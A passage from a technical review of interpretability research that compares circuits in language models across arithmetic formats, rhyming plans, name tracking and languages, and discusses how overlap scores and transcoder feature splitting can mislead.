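| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out expressions | Subject–verb agreement |
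|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out expressions | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for digits and words were almost interchangeable. Each did at least 93% as well on the other format as that format's own circuit. Results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B and the two smaller Qwen models. In Gemma-2-2B, the word circuit recovered only 0.26 on digits, compared with 0.41 for the digit circuit, but this model solved only 41% of the sums written in words.

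The researchers conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate, and that a circuit depends more on the ability a task requires than on the task's vocabulary. The arithmetic circuits failed completely on verb agreement, which supports this conclusion. The two structural tasks also had little in common. Each task's circuit scored below 0.2 on the other task, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 for the circuits on their own tasks.

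The separation between arithmetic and language is weaker when language circuits are tested on arithmetic. The agreement circuit recovered 0.24 on sums in digits, 40% as much as the digit circuit. The spelling circuit recovered 80% as much as the digit circuit, although spelling out an expression requires no calculation. The researchers suspect that the fixed 2.5% cutoff includes more connections than spelling needs. When they used the smallest circuit that recovered 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits transferred less well and the separation was clearer. The main experiments scored only the first token of each answer, which is a limited test of tasks with longer answers.

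The circuit for sums scored only 0.36 on the task of finding the first operation, and the circuit for that task scored 0.24 on sums. These scores are lower than one might expect, since a person has to know which operation comes first to calculate "6 + 2 * 5". The researchers suggest that models may not solve such sums in explicit steps, which would fit Nikankin and colleagues' view that arithmetic in models relies on many simple rules.

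### How circuits can differ and still work alike

An overlap score gives every unit equal weight, however much it contributes. Suppose two circuits share a quarter of their units, as the circuits for digits and English words do. If the shared units produce 80% of the effect in both tasks, either circuit can perform most of the other's function even though three quarters of its units are different. The results of Naganna and colleagues are consistent with this, since the overlap was highest among the most important neurons. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern among tasks from the same domain, whose average overlap was 0.129 for the top 0.1% of neurons and 0.098 for the top 1%.

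Some of the difference between circuits may also come from noise in the search. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly searched five Pythia models for the circuit behind one simple task, copying the token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were. Even between searches with equally common tokens, the average overlap between circuits was only 0.39 in the largest model and 0.80 in the smallest.

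These differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. The connections found under all five conditions recovered only 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy, but adding those found under most conditions raised this to at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Many connections seem interchangeable because the model has several routes for the same information, and a search may keep different routes on different runs.

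The overlap between formats should therefore be compared with chance and with the overlap between repeated searches in a single format, which is a more realistic upper limit than perfect overlap. The Pythia figures describe connections found by a different search method, so they can't serve as that limit for de Varda and colleagues' results.

### Why shared units may not mean a shared procedure

Some sharing is almost unavoidable when circuits are compared by whole MLP blocks, because every circuit in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) included every MLP block. Neurons are more specific, but a neuron that promotes answers between 150 and 180 could be useful whether the model adds two numbers, estimates their sum or recalls it.

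The choice of prompts also affects which units a circuit includes. De Varda and colleagues changed only the plus and minus signs, so a unit that represents 44 in the same way on both prompts scores zero, however important it is for the sum, whereas a unit that only distinguishes addition from subtraction can score highly. Part of the overlap between digits and words could therefore come from a shared representation of "+" and "plus" rather than a shared method of addition.

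To find out what the shared neurons do, Naganna and colleagues labelled the patterns each neuron responded to, such as a range of numbers or a particular remainder, separately in each format. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 30.6% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same types of label in all three formats, from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. This is a demanding standard because a neuron can have several labels, and randomly shuffling the labels gave about 5% at most on average. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the labels in two formats. But some types of label were so common that shuffled labels also overlapped substantially. For multiplication, the overlap was 0.57 for shuffled labels and 0.76 for the real ones.

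Most of the labels also concerned the result of the calculation. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 75% to 81% of the labels in each format concerned the result, and most of the rest concerned the numbers being added. This is good evidence that the model represents the answer in similar ways in symbols, code and word problems. It is weaker evidence that the formats share the steps leading to the answer, such as the one where lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku combine particular pairs of digits. To test those steps, researchers could suppress the neurons for a particular last digit in both a word problem and the matching sum in symbols, and check whether the two answers change in the same way.

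## Planned-word features in rhyming verse

In the arithmetic examples, a feature represents a step towards a number that the model is about to write. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features that become active several words before the word they represent. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their graph indicated that the model planned the second line, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads there. They had expected it to improvise, writing a plausible line word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

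### A plan at the line break

In the graph traced back from the word "rabbit", features at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "it" and "eet". The rhyme features activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline token, which marks the line break. The "rabbit" features then promote a separate group of features at the end of the second line that make the model say "rabbit".

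In a second graph, traced back from the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". The planned word therefore seems to influence the words leading up to it as well as the ending. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the earlier words to suit the new ending.

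The researchers also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at each token in turn, which affected the last word only when done at the newline. That test used one poem, but in a random sample of 25 others, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new ending breaks the rhyme, but the line leads naturally to it. One of the published "rabbit" lines ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as its form.

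Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they chose the carrot couplet from among the successes. The transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or the model may not always plan. The 70% figure doesn't show which explanation applies, because it measures how often the model follows an inserted plan rather than how often it makes one.

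### "Green" as a description and as a goal

The "green" feature came from a different poem, where it represented a planned ending. In ordinary text, it is active on the word "green", including misspellings. So one feature can represent both a word already on the page and a word the model has yet to write.

The transcoder guarantees part of this sharing, because a feature's decoder vectors are the same on every prompt. Any difference in the feature's role must come from the parts of the model that respond to it. In the poem, those parts have to keep "green" available for several words without causing the model to output it too early.

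One explanation is that the model has a single representation of the word and that its surroundings determine how the model uses it, much as other features determine whether Haiku outputs the sum 4+5 or multiplies it by 3. Another is that the model has two signals, one for reading "green" and one for planning it, that are similar enough to activate the same feature. The injections don't distinguish between these explanations because they add the transcoder's version of the signal. A more direct test would copy the model's own representation of "green" from a descriptive sentence to the line break of a poem and check whether the next line ends in "green".

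In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen found similar features in Qwen-3, a family of open models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". Features for accountants are already active at "is", and they appear to represent the word in general, not only plans to say it. In a Spanish version, where the model chooses between "el" and "la", the features respond to the English word for the planned noun, although English nouns have no grammatical gender.

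Much of the word feature's effect on the article runs through separate features for saying "a" or "an". The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the word feature but froze all the others. In another test, boosting the word features often made the model write the planned word but seldom the article. This better fits the first explanation, in which a general feature represents the planned word and other features help the model write what comes before it.

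### Telling planning from improvisation

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning, because a model's later outputs can be easy to predict from its internal state even when it has no need to plan, as when it counts 0, 2, 4, 6. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next in any case, so that would not be backward planning.

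Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned similar conditions into a search procedure. A sparse autoencoder feature counts as planning if it promotes a word that appears later in the output and if subtracting it early changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later word, and makes that word disappear. If the feature matters only just before the word, the model counts as improvising. The researchers excluded cases in which the word was already in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense.

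Gemma-2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last step, where the model combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short Python tasks that the same model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks.

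The procedure may label too much as planning. In one task, the model had to write a function to find the n-th tetrahedral number, and the procedure traced a plan to write the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. The model had not yet read what it had to compute when it reached "find", so the feature there can't represent a decision about the formula. Subtracting that feature must have changed the code in some other way.

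### Rhyming without planning the line

Larger Qwen-3 models were better at the simple tasks. The versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", and only the 14-billion version chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. On a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models could do the arithmetic and find that one dog was left, but still wrote "there are 1 dog". The 4- and 8-billion versions had some of the right features but didn't use them reliably, and multiplying the features' activity by five greatly improved the choice of "an".

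Couplets were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its graphs showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line. Attention then brought over features for the rhyme, such as one for words that rhyme with "stayed". These features represent sounds, so many different words would fit them.

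To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserted those from another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition. But the words it wrote before the rhyme were no better suited to the new rhyme than the original ones. With the new rhyme features still in place, the model produced the new rhyme about as often when completing the original line as when completing the line it had written under the intervention.

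A minority of the graphs contained features for one specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". When the researchers inserted such features into simple stories, larger models sometimes wrote a phrase that led to the word. This looks like planning over a few words, though the effect was sensitive to the strength of the intervention.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's internal states on lines with two different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it to the model's internal state at the end of a new first line. This shifted the rhyme in every model. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line the model had written and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first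 line. The model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and did about equally well on lines written under the intervention.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models, but some of the effect may have a cause other than planning. Lines that rhyme with "night" are more likely to be about darkness or stars, so the average difference could represent a topic as well as a sound, and a line about stars makes "night" a likely ending even without a plan to rhyme. Most models also responded best when the researchers intervened on the last word of the first line. Changing that word's representation may change which word the model is rhyming with, without affecting a plan for the next line.

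Planning for a particular word was weaker than planning for a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they changed the target word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma-2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. The "rabbit" and "green" experiments require planning for a particular word.

The planning mechanism doesn't seem to be shared between tasks. In Gemma-2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the intervention's effect on the wording of four example couplets. The heads that carried rhymes contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different circuits for articles and couplets, although both involve features for words the model has yet to write.

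### The line break in other models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately whether information about the rhyme is present at the line break and whether the model uses it. Simple probes could predict the rhyme from the newline in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and the signal was generally stronger in larger models. They then took the model's internal state from a couplet with a different rhyme and copied it in across all layers, at either the last word of the first line or the newline. They counted how often the second line took the other rhyme.

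| Model | Parameters | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 | 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 | 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Of the models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline for the rhyme. Around layer 30, the position that controlled the rhyme moved from the last word to the newline, and five attention heads carried most of the information across. In the other models, the last word continued to control the rhyme. Size alone can't explain this, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't use the newline. The experiment covers only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues used a different method and also found that Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline.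 They found the same for Gemma-2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) adds evidence from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one model to describe an internal state in words and another to turn the description back into a state. The description of Opus 4.6's state at the newline of the carrot couplet mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into states, and added the difference to the model's state at that token. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

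This result doesn't depend on a transcoder, so it is independent support for a plan at the line break. But because the edit changed several ideas at once, it can't show that a single unit for "rabbit" held the plan. Some of the new lines were also odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Attempts to reproduce the newline result in small models have so far failed. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, initially reported a replication in Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but later corrected it. The intervention had worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and not at the newline. A feature at that position can raise the probability of a word directly, so the intervention's success there is not evidence of a plan.

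*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a follow-up, ended the prompt at the newline so that the model had a whole line to write. In Gemma-2 2B, injecting a feature for a new rhyming word at the newline made that word the first of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line did not end with the new rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out." The feature made Gemma write "around" immediately, whereas the "green" feature made Haiku write "green" at the end of the line.

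Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, while Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a graph back from a planned word. Jacopin's search might therefore have missed features that held a plan in the small models. To check this, Jacopin replaced Gemma-2 2B's whole state at the newline with its state from a poem that differed only in the word setting the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two newline states differed, so they carried some information about the previous word, but the model did not detectably use it for the rhyme.

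Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation of it. The "around" and "green" features also show that a feature's label reveals little about its role. Both promote a recognisable word, but one acts on the next token and the other can guide a whole line. The experiments used different models and ways of choosing features, so they don't show whether a single model has both kinds of feature for the same word.

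## Overlap measured on heads, neurons and signals

Before attribution graphs, researchers compared circuits by listing their attention heads and MLP blocks, and found that the circuits shared many of them. Much of this work uses a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should continue with "Mary". It has to find the name that has appeared only once and copy it to the end of the sentence.

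Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) compared GPT-2 Medium's circuit for this task with its circuit for a task about colored objects. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models can also use the same components for a name-tracking prompt and its translation into another language.

Both results suggest that models reuse parts, but two tasks can share a head or an MLP block without sharing a method, because units that large can do several jobs. Studies from 2026 measured sharing in smaller units, such as single neurons, the connections between components, and the signals they carry. The amount of sharing they found depends heavily on the unit.

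### Same head, different signal

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace what makes a head attend to a token as well as which heads take part. Kamath and colleagues split a head's attention score into pairs of learned features. This method splits it along pairs of directions set by the head's own weights, so it needs no transcoder or autoencoder:

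$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_d)\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the receiving and supplying tokens, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the two directions in pair $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the pair's strength. The score is high when both tokens are strongly active along matching directions. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions.

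Franco and colleagues rank the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention to a token, then remove them one at a time until that attention falls below a threshold. They treat the removed signals as the cause of the attention. Repeating this for the heads that wrote those signals gives a circuit for a single prompt. The method stops at MLP blocks, so it can show that a block wrote a signal but not why.

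One study traced circuits for name-tracking prompts with 15 different wordings and with the names in either order. It compared two circuits by counting each combination of a connection and a direction as one item and measuring the overlap. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, another small open model, they fell into many smaller groups that followed the wording.

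The tenth head in GPT-2's tenth layer, labeled (9,9) because numbering starts at zero, helps explain the split by name order. It copies the correct name to the output in both groups, so it would count as shared in a list of components. But the signals that reach it at the last token are very different between the groups, and even point in partly opposite directions.

In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and head (9,9) then attends from "to" to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, this cue would pick out the wrong person, and the circuit relies instead on more general cues about repeated and parallel structures.

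These descriptions are less certain than the difference between the signals. A language model wrote them after reading texts in which each signal was strong. They passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, and passing means only that a description fits better than chance. The comparison of directions, which doesn't depend on the descriptions, shows that a head can have the same effect in two circuits but different inputs, and having the same effect is only part of having the same role.

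### Template first, then language

Franco and colleagues repeated the experiment with English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in mGPT, an open multilingual model, and confirmed that the four languages use many of the same components. When they also compared the signals, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. On average, reversing the two names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence did.

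This supports some sharing across languages, since a French circuit resembles an English circuit with the same name order more than it resembles a French circuit with the other order. It also shows that the signals carried by the shared components are partly language-specific. Counting heads alone would not reveal the splits by name order and language.

Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others, which suggests that related languages share more signals. To test this, Franco and colleagues calculated the average difference between circuits for each pair of languages and compared it with published measures of linguistic distance. The correlation was 0.83 for distance in syntax and 0.88 for distance in ancestry. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

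Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it rests on only six pairs from four languages. The pairs aren't independent, because each language appears in three of them. English is the only non-Romance language of the four, so the contrast between English and the rest could produce much of the correlation. A sample with several language families would be a much better test.

### Whole components and single neurons

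*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks at two levels of detail in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, name tracking, multiple-choice questions about colors in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers used attribution patching to find the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consists of the units that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

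When the units were heads and MLP blocks, circuits for different tasks were very similar. In the two Gemma-2 models, overlap between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for logic and name tracking were identical. An overlap of 0.62 between circuits of equal size means they share about 77% of their components.

Simple counting explains much of this. Gemma-2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and 10% of that total is about 24 components. Nearly all of the top components were MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks, they must have at least 22 in common, so

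$$J \ge \frac{22}{26} \approx 0.85$$

however different the tasks are. Some circuits also contained a few heads, which allows lower scores. The usual formula for chance overlap gives only 0.05 here, because it treats heads and MLP blocks as equally likely to be chosen. It would make an almost unavoidable result look like strong evidence of sharing.

The scores also depend on the attribution method. The researchers repeated the search with relevance patching, which calculates gradients differently. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 0.23 on average. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so switching methods changed the list of components more than switching tasks did.

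Neurons, by contrast, overlapped little between tasks, with an average of at most 0.12 in every model and at every circuit size. With the top 10% of neurons, the two sets of science questions overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, and no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19.

The scores are low partly because the circuits differ greatly in size. In Gemma-2 2B, the addition circuit contained about 850 neurons and the circuit for color questions contained about 6,900. Even if every addition neuron were also in the larger circuit, the overlap would be only 0.12. But the circuits also shared few neurons. On average, another task's circuit contained about 25 of the 850 addition neurons, compared with about nine for a random selection of the same size.

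### Removing another task's circuit

The researchers tested whether each circuit was specific to its task by setting the circuit's activity to zero and measuring the model's accuracy on all six tasks. Removing a task-specific circuit should lower accuracy on its own task more than on the others.

| Units in the circuit | Attribution method | Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
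|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Attribution patching | 0.7 percentage points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | Attribution patching | 29.4 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 percentage points |

Removing the components did a lot of damage, but with the first method the damage was almost the same whichever task they came from. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Results were similar when the researchers replaced each unit's activity with an average value instead of zero, so the unusual state that zeroing can create doesn't explain the contrast.

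Addition was the one clear exception among the component circuits. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on sums and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the components exclusive to that task harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

This makes the older findings about shared heads harder to interpret. If two tasks have 78% of their heads in common, they may use the same method, or both may rely on heads that almost any task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that seems to have little to do with the content. Another attended mainly to the tokens that mattered for the task, such as the digits in a sum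 or the names in a name-tracking prompt.

That second head may well be reusable in a useful sense, and the researchers acknowledge that models could benefit from developing such general routines. But tasks that otherwise have nothing in common would share a routine for attending to relevant words, so we learn little about how the model adds numbers or tracks names from finding the head in two circuits.

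The neuron circuits have a different weakness, which is that most of the important neurons changed from one example of a task to the next. For a typical model and task, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit belonged to the circuit for the whole task, compared with 89% of components. Low neuron overlap between two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms.

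### Versions of one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for such differences within a single task. They counted connections between components and kept the top 5%. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or kind of items. In name tracking, for example, they replaced Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y". In another task, the model is told which objects are in which boxes, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and must say what one of the boxes contains.

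The average overlap between versions ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the model, the task and the kind of change. Random selections of connections would overlap by 0.026. Circuits from two separate halves of the same dataset overlapped by 0.58, which is a more useful baseline. Many versions were therefore about as similar as two searches on the same kind of prompt, and only the lower scores suggest a real difference.

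Rai and colleagues then tested whether each circuit worked on the other version. As in the tests of arithmetic and language circuits, they left only the circuit's connections intact and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit did worse than the version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and seven in neither.

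Some of the failures are small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for names still recovered 78% of the model's preference on prompts with letters, compared with 92% for the letter circuit. Other failures are much larger. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues listed eight boxes and varied which one the prompt asked about. On prompts about the last box, the circuit for the first box recovered only 27%, compared with 93% for the circuit found on those prompts.

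The reverse transfer worked, with the circuit for the last box doing better on prompts about the first box than the circuit found on those prompts. The mechanism for the first box could be part of a larger one that also handles later boxes, or the two circuits could be different but share enough for one to work in both cases. An overlap score can't distinguish these possibilities because it is the same in both directions.

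Overlap also poorly predicted which transfers would work. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. In Llama, the circuits for names and letters overlapped by 0.38 and did not transfer in either direction. The circuits for sums in symbols and in words overlapped by only 0.35, yet each worked almost perfectly on the other format.

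Rai and colleagues also found that one circuit can combine two mechanisms. They searched for a single circuit on an equal mix of addition problems and questions about boxes. In Llama, this circuit recovered 92% of the model's preference on addition and 70% on the box questions. The circuits found on each task alone worked poorly on the other task. The addition circuit scored −17% on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 12% on addition. About 70% of the connections in the mixed circuit each appeared in only one of the two separate circuits.

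The same could happen with languages. A circuit found on pooled English and French prompts might work for both languages but still consist of two largely separate parts. To check, researchers would need to find a circuit on each language alone and test it on the other. Pooling doesn't always combine separate mechanisms, though. With a cruder attribution method, the mixed circuit worked well on addition but recovered only 8% on the boxes.

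### Learned features

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests in Gemma-2 2B whether features from sparse autoencoders, which are small but meant to represent meaningful concepts, avoid the problems of both components and neurons. The feature circuits contained about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits and were almost equally specific to their tasks, but they were only somewhat more consistent. On average, 17% of the features in an example's circuit belonged to the circuit for the whole task, compared with 9% of neurons in this model.

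Most of the improvement came from addition, where the figure rose from 4% to 41%. It stayed between 2% and 5% on the logic task and the science questions. The rise on addition fits the evidence that features for last digits, approximate sizes and sums recur across many problems.

In a study of name tracking, researchers found 256 features that were important in at least half of the prompts, but the model still answered every prompt correctly when these were removed. Removing the top features for each prompt instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers concluded that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The model could still be applying one procedure to different names, but a list of shared features would not reveal it.

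The features in that experiment came from the residual stream. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared attribution graphs made with a cross-layer transcoder, the same kind of tool that Lindsey and colleagues used. Their graphs trace back from the score of a probe for a concept instead of from the next token. One probe distinguishes true statements from false ones, and another distinguishes questions that need several steps of reasoning from those that need a single fact.

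Palit and colleagues expected truthfulness and reasoning to be the most similar of their four concepts, but the average overlap between the two sets of graphs was below 0.07 at every combination of layers. In the last layers, a prompt had at most about 40 shared features, roughly 250 found only in the truthfulness graph and 460 found only in the reasoning graph, so about one in seven truthfulness features was shared. The overlap was close to zero when one graph came from an early layer and the other from a late one.

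Low overlap between concepts doesn't by itself show that they are separate, because Palit and colleagues also describe the overlap between prompts for the same concept as low. The graphs do have a common core of features. For each concept, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Jaccard overlap obscures this core because it gives those few features the same weight as hundreds that appear on only one prompt.

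Graphs made this way can also overlap much more. On prompts about truthfulness, Palit and colleagues compared the graph for the probe with the ordinary graph for the next token. About 190 features were in both graphs, 168 only in the probe's and 297 only in the next token's, an overlap of 0.29. Removing the shared features lowered the probe's score by 93% and changed the next token on 67% of prompts, so they mattered for both the probe and the next token.

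A shared feature can relate differently to two concepts. One feature common to both sets of graphs was active on ordinary function words. When it was present, the truthfulness score tended to be higher and the reasoning score lower. This is a correlation, not the result of an intervention, but it is another reason not to assume that a shared feature plays the same role for both concepts.

### Reading a score at each level

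| Unit | Circuits compared | Overlap | Most useful baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Different tasks in Gemma-2 | 0.62–1.00 | Unrelated tasks, with the same attribution method |
| MLP neurons | Different tasks | At most 0.19, except for the science questions | Different examples of one task |
| Connections | Versions of one task | 0.30–0.66 on average | Two halves of one dataset (0.58) |
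| Signals | Prompts in different languages | Higher for the same name order | Prompts in one language with the same template |
| Transcoder features | Truthfulness and reasoning | Below 0.07 | Different prompts for one concept |

High overlap scores are normal for heads and MLP blocks, so they are weak evidence that a model solves two tasks the same way. A high score is informative only if it is clearly higher than for unrelated tasks, or if removing the shared components harms the two tasks more than others. A low score would be more surprising, but only if both circuits were found with the same technique.

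For neurons and features, high scores are more informative than low ones. Two tasks are unlikely to share many of these units by accident, so the overlap between the two sets of science questions probably isn't chance, though it could come from the multiple-choice format as well as the scientific content. Low scores are ambiguous because the units also vary between examples of one task, and a transcoder may split one concept into several narrower features. It would therefore be fairer to compare the ten features that survived pruning in all three antonym graphs with the number that survive across three English prompts with the same meaning but different wording, rather than with an ideal of 27 out of 27.

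Comparing connections and signals reveals differences that comparing lists of components misses, but it can also make one mechanism look like several. A connection may be missing from one circuit because another route carries the same information, and a signal may change because the model identifies the same name by a different cue. Testing each circuit on the other prompts is the best way to find out whether such a difference matters. For signals, researchers could insert the signal from a Spanish prompt into the matching French prompt and check whether the head still attends to the right name.

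## What the replacement model can hide or invent

Much of the evidence for shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a replacement model, which only approximates the original. This evidence will understate how much Haiku shares between prompts if the transcoder splits one concept among several features, and overstate it if researchers give one label to features that do different things. Other errors change the path a computation appears to take, and their effect on apparent sharing varies.

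### One concept divided among many features

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a general feature for saying "during" would be. There was none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. (A dictionary is the full set of features from one training run.)

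Feature splitting divides a general concept among several narrower features. It can lead to feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a feature for US cities might respond to every city except New York and Los Angeles, because those two have features of their own.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain how splitting could arise. Suppose that a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" as three directions, and that "pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is. A dictionary with room for only one feature will learn something close to "pet". With room for two, the best choice is to combine "pet" with "dog" in one feature and with "cat" in the other. Each text then needs one active feature instead of two, but no feature is active on both dog texts and cat texts, so "pet" seems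 to have disappeared. With room for three, "pet" can return if training allows enough features to be active at once.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern in autoencoders for an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. A small dictionary had a feature for the initial letter "a". A medium-sized one instead had narrower features for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", and the largest had the general feature again. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features per text as the largest one.

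This may help explain the "during" result. Ameisen and colleagues increased the sparsity penalty as they enlarged Haiku's dictionary, and the average number of active features fell. The stronger penalty, as well as the larger dictionary, could therefore have made the features narrower. Repeating the test on a large transcoder with a weaker penalty would help separate the two causes, though its graphs would contain more features and be harder to read.

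Lindsey and colleagues describe the generality they detect as "only a lower bound" because of splitting. Two different features may contribute to the same mechanism, which a count of shared features will miss. This argument applies to the ten features that survived pruning in all three antonym graphs, and to the overlap between translated paragraphs. It applies less well to conclusions that depend on how researchers label features, because a label can make two mechanisms look like one.

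### One label for several mechanisms

Ameisen and colleagues relied on examples of text and mistook the "_6 + _9" feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5, which made it seem much more widely shared than it is. They also had trouble telling apart features that estimate size with different precision. Some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers, perhaps only because those numbers were common in the texts.

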